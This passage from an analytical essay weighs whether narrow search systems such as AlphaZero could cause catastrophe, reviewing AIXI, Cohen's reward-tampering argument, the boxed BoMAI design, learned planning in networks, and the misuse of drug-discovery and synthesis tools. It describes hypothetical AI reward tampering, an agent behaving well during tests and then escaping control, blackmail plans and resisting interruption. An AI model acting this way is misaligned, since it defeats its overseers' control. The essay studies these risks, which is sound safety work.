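Carlsmith thinks that older writing on AI risk, including some of his own, skipped this step by imagining a system so powerful that it could hardly fail. When success is almost certain, any advantage from taking power is reason enough to try. Weaker systems might not try to take power even if it would be useful to them. He also wrote that existing agents satisfied many of the agency and motivation prerequisites. If he is right, some mixture of limited ability, poor prospects of success and decent motives has probably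 kept general agents from attempting a takeover, though it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

AlphaZero never reaches this calculation. It has no rogue option to compare with its honest one.

### Two ways out of a narrow domain

Bengio and colleagues think narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. Their examples are programs that predict protein structures, play chess and detect cancer in medical images, some of which outperform both people and the best general systems in their fields. They also suggest using a safe general system to generate training examples for a narrow one. If developers chose a domain far from persuasion and hacking, the narrow system could be superhuman and very useful, yet unable to escape by itself.

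They add two exceptions for narrow systems that are agents that aim to preserve themselves. Several such agents with complementary skills might collude, or one might find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

Collusion is difficult for narrow systems. A hacking program and a persuasion program would be formidable together, but to propose a partnership, one must represent the other, recognise what it can do and have a way to reach it. A program that can do this already models much more than its own speciality. Training might instead produce cooperation that neither program represents, much as selection produced a tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents. Like any accidental exploit, such cooperation would be fragile, because neither program could work out a new approach once people intervened.

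A more realistic route is for people to connect the programs. Carlsmith imagines a company automating the work of its chief executive with several modules. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The assembly is directed at raising the company's earnings, though no single module is. This exception is consistent with the claim that catastrophe requires breadth, because the assembly has that breadth, but someone inspecting the components one at a time could miss it.

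The second exception depends almost entirely on the domain. AlphaZero's training makes each version stronger than the last, but every version plays by the same rules and has the same moves available. A program that specialises in AI research, by contrast, produces other AI systems, which can have any model, outputs or objective. Such a program could be narrow in subject and still produce a general system, so its narrowness offers little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues include programming and AI research among the dangerous capabilities for this reason.

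### Whether a chess engine has goals

Writers who hold the central position often use chess programs to illustrate what pursuing a goal looks like. One example is *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *The Problem* argues that a superintelligent system would very likely behave in a goal-oriented way. It calls human extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development, and MIRI's research leaders put the probability at over 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response.

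The LessWrong post *Chess bots do not have goals* objected to the illustration, arguing that an engine is not "trying to win" in any sense that extends beyond legal moves. Once training is over, the engine gets no reward for winning. It doesn't protest at an opponent's illegal moves, bait weak players into mistakes or look for more games. Very few of the many possible objectives that look like "win" when the only choices are chess moves would still look like it in the wider world. Training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few, and any part of the network devoted to the outside world would be wasted.

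The point about reward is weak for a program that searches, because AlphaZero gets no reward during a match but still steers towards a win. The point about extension is much stronger. AlphaZero's training doesn't determine what it would "want" if somebody gave it arms and a bank account, and there is probably no correct answer.

The author also thought that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and many others believe even a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A commenter who works at MIRI and helped to write *The Problem* had never heard anyone express that belief. (Omohundro's chess robot comes close, but he assumes that it can model and act in the world.) The commenter said that the document uses chess for a more modest purpose, to answer people who say that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks or never pursue a goal steadily over a long period. If a program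 can be superhuman at a game with some number of variables, it is plausible that one could eventually be superhuman with vastly more. Chess does refute both claims, but it is much weaker evidence about the real world, which differs from a game in more than the number of variables because nobody can give the program a complete set of rules.

The MIRI employee accepted that chess engines pursue goals but gave another reason for not fearing them. A chess engine has so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check whether any could kill everyone. Nobody can do this for a general system, because a hundred-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10 to the power of 470 possible forms, and whether one is dangerous depends on who reads it.

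The author replied that what matters is how narrow the training is, since a language model trained to play chess would not come to prefer chess or want to win. The author had suggested a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, as an example of a useful and safe system. The MIRI employee guessed that the great majority of provers are basically safe even under heavy optimisation, though some ways of building one might not be.

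AlphaZero is narrow by both criteria, and a general agent is narrow by neither. To see what each criterion explains, we need systems that are narrow by only one of them.

| | Few outputs | Unlimited outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | AlphaZero | Theorem prover trained only on formal proofs |
| Broad training | Language model that can only submit chess moves | General agent |

If the theorem prover has learned only from formal mathematics, it is safe because its training was narrow. It has learned nothing about the people who read its proofs, let alone how to manipulate them. There is still no limit to the number of proofs it could write, so counting its outputs would make it look more dangerous than it is.

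The restricted language model's training, by contrast, covers people, computers and power, so the author's criterion offers no reassurance. But the model's outputs have barely enough room to convey a plan. Choosing among about 35 legal moves conveys roughly five bits of information, so forty moves convey about as much as 25 typed characters. To take over the world, the model would have to rely on one message of that length per game, and the recipient would have to be looking for it.

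Each criterion concerns a different part of the planner. Training largely determines the world model and any objective the system acquires, while outputs are the action space. Either narrow training or narrow outputs seems to be enough to prevent a takeover, which fits Bengio and colleagues' claim that removing one pillar is sufficient. However, counting outputs does not show what they are connected to. A missile system may have only two outputs, launch and wait, but checking what they control would easily show that the system is unsafe.

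### The same demand on two systems

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote a post about the connection between long tasks and wanting. A commenter on it asked readers to imagine placing the same demand on two different systems by training both never to lose at chess. The first sees only the board and can output only moves. The second is a powerful model trained on all the data humanity has, and it can output any text.

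The first system can avoid losing by winning or drawing, and more training makes it better at both. The commenter doubted that any achievable amount of training would make it aware of its situation, since nothing about mapping board positions to moves rewards such awareness.

The second system has many more ways to win. It could play well, talk its opponent into resigning, threaten him, or write a program that tampers with the scoring. The commenter thought that under extreme pressure never to lose, such a system would probably start to use the world outside the board.

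Others in the discussion were not convinced. One expected ordinary chess training to produce a familiar language model that also played excellent chess, unless somebody deliberately rewarded it for threats and tricks. This objection is fair, because although a broad model makes such tricks possible, training reinforces them only if they improve the result. Threatening the opponent never does so when the training games take place in a sealed program that reads only moves.

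The demand never to lose at chess was also badly chosen, because the surest way to meet it is never to play. The commenter who proposed the example conceded that it might produce a system that refuses to play, and another participant recalled a program that learned to pause Tetris for ever when it was about to lose. Refusing to play requires no money, allies or spare computers, so a superhuman optimiser given this demand might settle on something completely harmless. If the demand were to win as many games as possible, as it is for Omohundro's robot, refusing would not work and extra resources would help.

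The comparison therefore supports a weaker form of the central position than the commenter intended. A broader system given the same demand is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Whether it is dangerous depends on what its training rewards and on whether the goal has an easy, harmless solution.

### Long tasks and persistent steering

A system could still be broad and capable without pursuing any goal very hard. Soares argues that this combination won't last, because he thinks the ability to complete long tasks is more or less the same thing as the tendency to behave as if one wanted something.

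Soares reasons that a long project in the real world never goes to plan. Suppliers fail, people change their minds, and the first three designs don't work. A system that succeeds anyway must keep noticing that it is off course and finding another way to its target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the term describes what the system does and implies nothing about feelings. He doesn't assume that the target will be the one its developers intended.

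Recovering from mistakes makes a system much more likely to finish a long project. Suppose each of a project's 100 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong. A system that cannot recover from a mistake will finish about 37% of the time, while one that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes will finish about 90% of the time. Developers who select for completed projects will therefore strongly favour systems that recover, whether or not they set out to build something persistent.

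Agents have improved at long tasks. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best models matched good programmers only on jobs of a few hours and fell behind on longer ones. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could hardly do this without recovering from many errors, so Soares seems to be right on the narrow point about persistence.

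The link between persistence and danger is less clear. AlphaZero often recovers from setbacks in games of a hundred moves or more, but the only obstacles it faces are its opponent's moves. A general agent running a company might face obstacles such as a budget limit, a suspicious auditor or an engineer about to switch it off. Soares's argument depends on the agent treating these like any other setback. A human manager who works tirelessly to get around a late delivery doesn't usually try to get around the auditor too, and we don't know how reliably training can teach AI systems to make that distinction.

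Critics have also questioned whether selecting for good results would produce the most relentless kind of agent. In one discussion, a participant imagined asking a planner how to beat a grandmaster. The planner suggests asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. He realizes that his opponent knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose. A critic agreed that blackmail would make winning more certain than good chess would, but argued that good chess is enough to do the task very well, so a developer who selects for very good performance might never get a planner that resorts to blackmail. I find this persuasive for tasks where ordinary methods nearly always succeed, but less so for tasks that are extremely hard by ordinary methods, where the unscrupulous plan might be the only one that works.

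A related objection is that the long tasks people want done are not typical of possible goals. Somebody who orders a stadium wants it by a certain date and within a budget, and a system can work towards that for years and then stop. Instrumental convergence describes what would help with most possible goals, so it is weaker evidence about the goals that customers and developers choose. Carlsmith similarly knows of no strong argument that systems with unlimited time horizons would be commercially useful, although he expects demand for some with fairly long horizons, such as systems that help a company grow over five years.

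People have also been poor at predicting which abilities a task requires. Carlsmith warns against assuming that machines must plan to do something because humans do it by planning. People might have expected StarCraft, a complicated strategy game, to require explicit long-range planning, or driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on. In 2021 it was unclear whether the best StarCraft program planned in this sense, and self-driving cars managed with very little understanding beyond the road. Carlsmith still thinks the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness is the strongest reason to expect people to build systems that have both. He would be substantially reassured if systems without them turned out to be able to do the same work.

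## The claim that search becomes dangerous when its model covers the world

AlphaZero's simulator contains only a board game, but MCTS can run on any simulator. Some researchers therefore see MCTS as a general planning method that people have so far used mostly on small problems. They think a strong search becomes dangerous once its model covers the world. The theory behind this view is older than AlphaGo and concerns an agent that plans over every world a computer could simulate.

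### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised this agent, AIXI, in the early 2000s as a mathematical ideal. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its rule for choosing an action at time t:

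next action = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, m is how many steps ahead AIXI looks, and the brackets after each maximum or sum show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) is the world model. It adds up the weights of all programs q that, given AIXI's actions, reproduce everything AIXI has observed so far and go on to produce the future under consideration. A program's length in bits is ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves its weight.
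- [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] is the objective, the total reward in that future.
- The alternating maxima and sums are the search. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each maximum picks AIXI's best response.

The weights favor simple explanations. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. If the program for even numbers took 10 bits and the program for the formula took 30, AIXI would weight 10 as the next number about a million times as heavily as 58.

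Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments, with simpler ones counting more.

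Chess engines do badly on this measure. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 20 bits, and the last is chess. An engine that earns 1 at chess and 0.05 in each of the others scores about 0.02. A crude learner that earns 0.6 and 0.5 in the simpler two and nothing at chess scores about 0.21. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, pointing out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

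AIXI gets the highest possible score. This is not very surprising, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. The formula still shows that AIXI's generality comes entirely from its model, since its search is an ordinary one that looks ahead and takes the branch with the best average.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate its sum over all programs, and its tree of futures grows exponentially with the number of steps.

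### An approximation that runs on a workstation

Veness and colleagues, including David Silver, who was later the lead researcher on AlphaGo, replaced both impossible parts with practical ones. They searched with a form of MCTS in which each node is a history of actions and observations, because the agent does not know the true state of its environment. The agent simulates futures using a model it has learned.

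They adapted context tree weighting, a data compression method, for the model. It turns the agent's history into a string of bits and predicts each bit from the ones just before it. For every recent pattern, it counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and a zero give 0.7. It then averages over all trees of these patterns up to a fixed depth, giving smaller trees more weight to imitate AIXI's preference for short programs. The same group wrote in a shorter account of the work, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved".

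The agent learned nine small tasks without receiving their rules. In eight, it came close to the best possible performance, given the resources available.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps of experience | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Find one of four cells without seeing where it is | 5,000 | 250 |
| Cheese Maze | Find cheese in a maze where some places look alike | 2,500 | 500 |
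| Tiger | Listen, then open the door without a tiger behind it | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen while seated and stand before opening | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 4×4 Grid | Reach a corner without seeing where it is | 25,000 | 500 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent with one predictable habit | 10,000 | 5,000 |
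| Kuhn poker | Play poker with a deck of three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 |

The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man in which the player can see only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and can faintly smell food. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. More experience and more simulations both improved its score.

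The tree search itself mattered little in most of the tasks. Veness and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler planner, which tries each first move many times, continues with random moves, and picks the first move with the best average result. Results were nearly the same in six of the eight tasks and somewhat worse in rock-paper-scissors. In Extended Tiger, where the agent must take several steps in the right order, the reward per step fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The researchers concluded that in such modest tasks, an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

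Their model was very weak. It used at most the last 96 bits of history, and each step in Pac-Man takes up 26 bits, so the agent based its predictions on fewer than four moves. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. These limits on its performance also explain why it was harmless. An agent that remembers fewer than four moves of Pac-Man cannot represent the person running the experiment, and its only outputs were four directions. It was general in the sense that nobody had to tell it which game it was playing, but its model covered very little of the world.

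### Searching over plans

Search could become dangerous if its model covered much more of the world. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, responded to people who hoped to build AI as a tool, meaning software that looks for solutions and leaves people to act on them. Bostrom thought a powerful enough search could still do harm. It might return a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, with terrible results for whoever carries it out. The search might also do harm while it is running. A sophisticated program has to decide where to look first, what information to gather and how to use its computing power, so it may plan its own work. Those plans could include getting more computers or stopping people from interrupting it.

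AlphaZero also manages its own search, since its selection rule determines which branch to examine next, but it can choose only among branches of the game tree. Bostrom's second danger requires a program that can represent its own hardware and the people around it, and can affect them while it runs. A harmful answer requires less of the program, because the people who follow the plan carry out the actions.

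*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post that paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, says the danger lies in the plans themselves. Its example is a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values take far more information to specify than the goal does. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, would therefore tend to return a harmful plan even though it never acts. People could inspect its plans before using them, but they might not recognise the bad ones, and they might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

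Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky had prompted the post, replied by replacing curing cancer with other tasks, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task but is plainly wrong about chess, so something other than its structure must determine where the danger begins.

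The chess task is ambiguous, and the two ways of reading it give very different planners.

| | A problem on a board | An event in the world |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Rules of chess | The opponent, the organisers and their computers, as well as the rules |
| Action space | Legal moves | Any advice that people might follow |
| Objective | Checkmate | A recorded win over a grandmaster |
| What a longer search finds | Deeper lines of play | Better chess, but also ways to arrange the match or weaken the opponent |

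One participant remarked that, given this task, you or I would get a copy of Stockfish rather than study chess. That plan is sensible and harmless, but it already involves actions beyond moves on the board. Another participant suggested that a powerful enough optimiser might drug the grandmaster.

A third participant proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Chess is easy and isolated from the world, settling the Riemann hypothesis is hard but also isolated, and founding a large company is hard and involves the world at every stage. Ngo accepted the general idea but asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody had a good answer. He wanted to know how agent-like the first system able to do each task would be. He hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science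 would be much worse at taking over the world, whereas Yudkowsky, as Ngo understands him, thinks intelligence and agency are too closely linked for that.

The claim about "most plans" is also weak because no practical search samples evenly from all possible plans. AlphaZero's network directs its search towards moves that have tended to work, and a language model proposes plans that resemble what people write. The proportion of harmful plans among all possible plans is therefore a poor guide to the proportion among the first hundred that a system considers.

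A larger search is more likely to find a rare, dangerous plan. Suppose that a system proposes a ruthless plan only once in a million tries, but its scoring rule ranks that plan above all others. A search over 100 proposals has a 0.01% chance of returning the plan, while a search over ten million has a chance above 99.99%. More computing power only makes AlphaZero better at chess, but it could make this system much more dangerous without any change to its model, actions or objective.

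Some readers of *Superintelligence* doubted that a search could turn into an agent if people could inspect its steps. One gave the example of a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. An engineer can pause it at any point and predict exactly what it will do next, even without knowing what answer it will reach. This is a good reply to the idea that a search might start making plans of its own, at least when people wrote every step. But inspecting the steps offers little protection against a harmful answer, because an engineer could follow each step of the search for a ruthless plan and still fail to see what the plan would do to people. The reply also applies only partly to AlphaZero, because its network is much harder to read than its search tree.

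### Agents that work out what their reward means

The researcher Michael Cohen makes a more detailed case against planners that model the world, which focuses on the objective. The rules of chess determine who has won, but in the real world somebody has to tell an agent how well it is doing, and the agent has to interpret the message. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent can never be sure what the message refers to.

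Their example is a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 according to how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen: the reward depends on the number on the box, or on the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises to 1, the agent has learned that it can maximize its reward by controlling what the camera reads, without improving the world.

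The agent has a reason to guard the paper because somebody might take it away. It could always do a little more to protect its future rewards, and each step would take energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder, a technology news site, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind is probably incompatible with humanity's survival.

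The conclusion rests on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations of how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers had in mind.
4. Testing the explanations against each other costs it little.
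5. If people can't show on theoretical grounds that something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
6. The agent can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest it is possible to win.

AlphaZero fails at the first of these because it has no explanations of where its reward comes from. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen compares two other kinds of chess program. One that simply tries to win could collect reward at a superhuman rate without reasoning about reward, while one that tries to maximise reward might consider whether there is any way to get it besides winning.

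Critics reply that agents trained with rewards need not pursue reward, just as people don't spend their lives maximising dopamine. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game, and he sees no reason it would stop doing so elsewhere. The criticism is weak against AIXI or MuZero, whose designers wrote the pursuit of reward into the planning formula. It is stronger against language models, because training with rewards only shapes what they do, and nobody knows exactly which goals result.

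Cohen calls an AI "sufficiently advanced" if it could take over the world if it wanted to. He does not think merely human-level systems pose an existential risk, except by helping people create stronger ones. In the essay, he adds up what he considers optimistic estimates of the chances of various routes to survival and gets at most 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Many of these estimates are guesses about politics, such as a 20% chance that governments successfully enforce a ban, so the total deserves less confidence than the argument about the camera.

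In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues extended the concern to all long-term planning agents, systems that choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. They argue that testing is unlikely to expose the danger. A capable agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent may also give it a real opportunity to escape control. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Without the capability condition, the ban would also cover harmless programs with long horizons, such as one that plans a railway timetable for the next ten years.

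### A general planner that stops caring when the door opens

An earlier paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a planner that keeps the broad model but gives up the long horizon. Like AIXI, it considers a vast range of possible worlds and is impossible to run. It differs from AIXI in its surroundings and in what it maximises.

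BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, by which time its rewards are final, so gaining power outside would not increase them. AlphaZero likewise maximises only the result of the current game, so nothing that happens afterwards counts in its choice of moves.

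The camera problem also arises here, though less obviously. After the operator leaves, the reward still exists as a number in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might consider persuading the operator to start a process outside that eventually changes this number. One explanation of reward is that it is what the operator typed. Another is that it is whatever the memory ends up holding. Both give the same rewards until someone tampers with the memory. To favour the first explanation, which is harmless, the designers penalise world models for the memory they need to predict rewards during an episode. Predicting the room alone should take less memory than predicting both the room and the outside world.

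Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who demonstrates the tasks, and that with a severe enough penalty it will probably lose all interest in outside power. The proofs need several assumptions:

- The true world is among the possibilities BoMAI considers.
- Any accurate model in which outside events influence the current rewards needs more memory than the true model.
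- The room lets no information out while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is the least certain. The researchers' evidence for it is that, among successful programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This is encouraging but far from showing that the assumption holds for models of the world. Their guarantee also covers only the long run. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door stops its rewards, well before it understands the outside world, but they have not proved this.

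A safe BoMAI would also be less useful than it first appears. The operator has to judge its work before leaving the room, so BoMAI earns reward for proposing a cancer treatment that sounds convincing, whether or not it would work. Cohen and colleagues suggest that later episodes could look for flaws in earlier answers. That might work for mathematical arguments, but testing a treatment requires a clinical trial that takes years. People who want a system to run a company will probably prefer one that optimizes for next year's results, so the design doesn't remove the case for regulation.

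### Whether today's models search

Language models come closer to a broad world model than anything Veness and colleagues had. They can describe what would probably happen if a shop doubled its prices or a guard left a door unlocked. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Shibo Hao and colleagues had a language model propose actions and predict the resulting situations, and ran MCTS over its predictions. On block-stacking puzzles, a model with 33 billion parameters using this search did better than the much stronger GPT-4 reasoning one step at a time.

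Andy Zhou and colleagues instead ran a tree search over real attempts at tasks such as programming and buying things in a simulated online shop. Their method, Language Agent Tree Search (2023), needs an environment that can return to an earlier state so that the agent can try something else. This is easy with code or a copy of a website, but not with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Outside a simulator, a planner has to rely on predictions, so the quality of its model again limits how well it can plan.

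DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to repeat AlphaZero's success with language and failed. In the paper introducing its reasoning model R1 (January 2025), it described breaking answers into steps, searching over them with MCTS guided by a value network, and training on the results. It gave two reasons for the failure. First, a language model chooses each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, whereas a chess position has about 35 legal moves. Limiting how far each node could branch led the search to mediocre answers. Second, the company struggled to train a value network that could judge half-finished reasoning, so the cycle in which better values improve the search did not start. MCTS still helped when added to a finished model. R1 instead learned by writing complete answers and receiving rewards for correct ones.

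DeepSeek's experience counts against the idea that developers will simply attach AlphaZero's algorithm to a model of the world. It is weaker evidence that general models don't plan, because a network can learn to predict the results of a search without running one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15 billion examples and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these values. To play, it scores each legal move and takes the best, without looking further ahead.

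It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

| Program | Without search | With MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chess transformer | 2299 | not tested |
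| AlphaZero (value network alone) | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network alone) | 2418 | 2858 |

Search still adds more than 400 points to both engines, so the networks have not learned everything that search provides. But the transformer, which learned from the results of searches Stockfish ran in advance, plays better than almost any human, and a rule that banned explicit search would not apply to it.

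Some networks appear to have learned to look ahead by themselves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's policy network, which picks a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could identify the best move two turns later from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity for that future move's square damaged the network's choice of current move much more than interfering elsewhere, which suggests that the network uses the information.

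Anthropic's researchers found something similar in a language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often had candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word inside the network, the model wrote a line with a different ending. These plans are only a few moves or a few words long. They show that planning can arise in training without anyone programming it, but not whether a model also plans over weeks or for goals of its own.

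The objection that people can inspect a search is much weaker here. MCTS counts its visits to every move it considers, while researchers needed special experiments to detect one rhyme in advance. In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), Abram Demski, who has worked on the theory of agents at MIRI, raised a related concern about o1, the OpenAI model that popularised long written reasoning. OpenAI trained o1 with rewards for good answers, which Demski thought gave up two advantages of earlier language models.

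One was that language models had picked up human concepts from text. Asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, GPT-4 does not count exterminating all life as a success, although nobody had to define "success" for it. Demski feared that strong optimisation for reward would bring back the need to specify values exactly. The other was that the models' written reasoning more or less showed how they had reached an answer. Rewarding a model for its answers reinforces any text that helps it earn the reward, including shorthand that a human reader can't understand.

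Several people who replied were less worried. One thought models that reason out loud could be safer than the alternatives if training kept the reasoning faithful. Another pointed out that o1 still depends on its original knowledge of language to decide what to try next, and that only subjects with huge amounts of checkable data, such as mathematics, were likely to pull it far from ordinary English. Ambitious real-world projects provide much less data. That may slow the change, but a company that trains on millions of software tasks might still collect enough data to cause it.

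A further reply ranked four kinds of system from safest to most dangerous: language models with little reward training, run inside a program that people wrote; models trained to reason at length, with measures to keep the reasoning readable; the same models without those measures; and models that reason in internal numbers instead of text. The commenter expected capability to rise in the same order and companies to move steadily down the list. The commenter argued that readable reasoning would let people notice when training had produced bad values, though it would not give a system good ones. The commenter therefore thought it urgent to make the second kind work well enough that developers would stay with it.

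## The claim that narrow systems can be catastrophic in human hands

The positions so far concern what a machine might do against its operators' wishes. But a technology can kill large numbers of people without any such conflict. A bomb, for example, has no goals or model of the world, but it kills people when somebody decides to drop it. On this view, narrow AI could similarly contribute to a catastrophe as one part of something that people or institutions do.

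Narrow systems might lead to catastrophe in three main ways. Somebody might misuse a narrow tool to make a weapon. An institution with great destructive power might rely on a tool that fails. Or many limited systems might together weaken a society's ability to recover from shocks. Narrow search might also add to the danger indirectly, by speeding up the development of general systems.

### Misuse

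Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, accepted an invitation to tell a Swiss arms-control conference how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its software proposed new molecules and penalized those likely to be toxic. To prepare the talk, the company's researchers made the software reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022). The molecules, none of which the company made, included an extremely lethal nerve agent and new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic.

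The researchers changed only the objective. The software's model of chemistry and its possible outputs stayed the same, and it became no more general. Reversing AlphaZero's objective would produce a program that is extremely good at losing chess games. The drug software is more worrying because its outputs describe molecules that people can try to make.

The result is less alarming than the number 40,000 makes it sound. The new molecules' toxicity is only predicted, and governments have known how to make nerve agents for decades, so a lack of designs hasn't been what held attackers back. Biological tools are a more plausible route to death on a catastrophic scale, because pathogens spread from person to person and poisons don't.

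The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on these tools. Researchers have used a model trained on biological data to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria rather than people. One study found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Concern about such systems also led the US government to set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data in a 2023 order, which it has since revoked.

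Chemists also use MCTS to plan how to make molecules. Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2018, treated the problem as a kind of game. The program starts from the target molecule and works backwards. Each position is a set of molecules still to be made, each move is a chemical reaction in reverse, and the program wins when it has reduced everything to readily available ingredients.

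The search uses three neural networks, trained on about 12 million published reactions. One selects at most 50 moves at each step from about 300,000 rules. Another discards reactions that probably wouldn't work, and a third quickly plays out the rest of the route to estimate how promising a position is. Segler and colleagues tested the program on 497 molecules that chemists first reported after the training data ended. With five seconds per molecule, it found routes for more than 80% of them. A simpler search using the same kind of network found routes for 40%, and one using a handwritten formula found none. With a minute per molecule, the figures were 92%, 71% and 4%.

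In a blind comparison, 45 chemists preferred the program's routes to published ones 57% of the time, which *World Programs for Model-Based Learning and Planning* (2019) treats as a tie. But the chemists were judging written plans, and the same paper warns that a strong planner can exploit flaws in its simulator and produce plans that fail in reality. These flaws are hard to remove in chemistry because chemists seldom publish failed reactions. Segler and colleagues had to invent 100 million failed reactions to train their filter, which also ignores reaction conditions. Later work on synthesis planning, reviewed in *SureRoute* (2026), treats the feasibility of real reactions as uncertain and only partly known.

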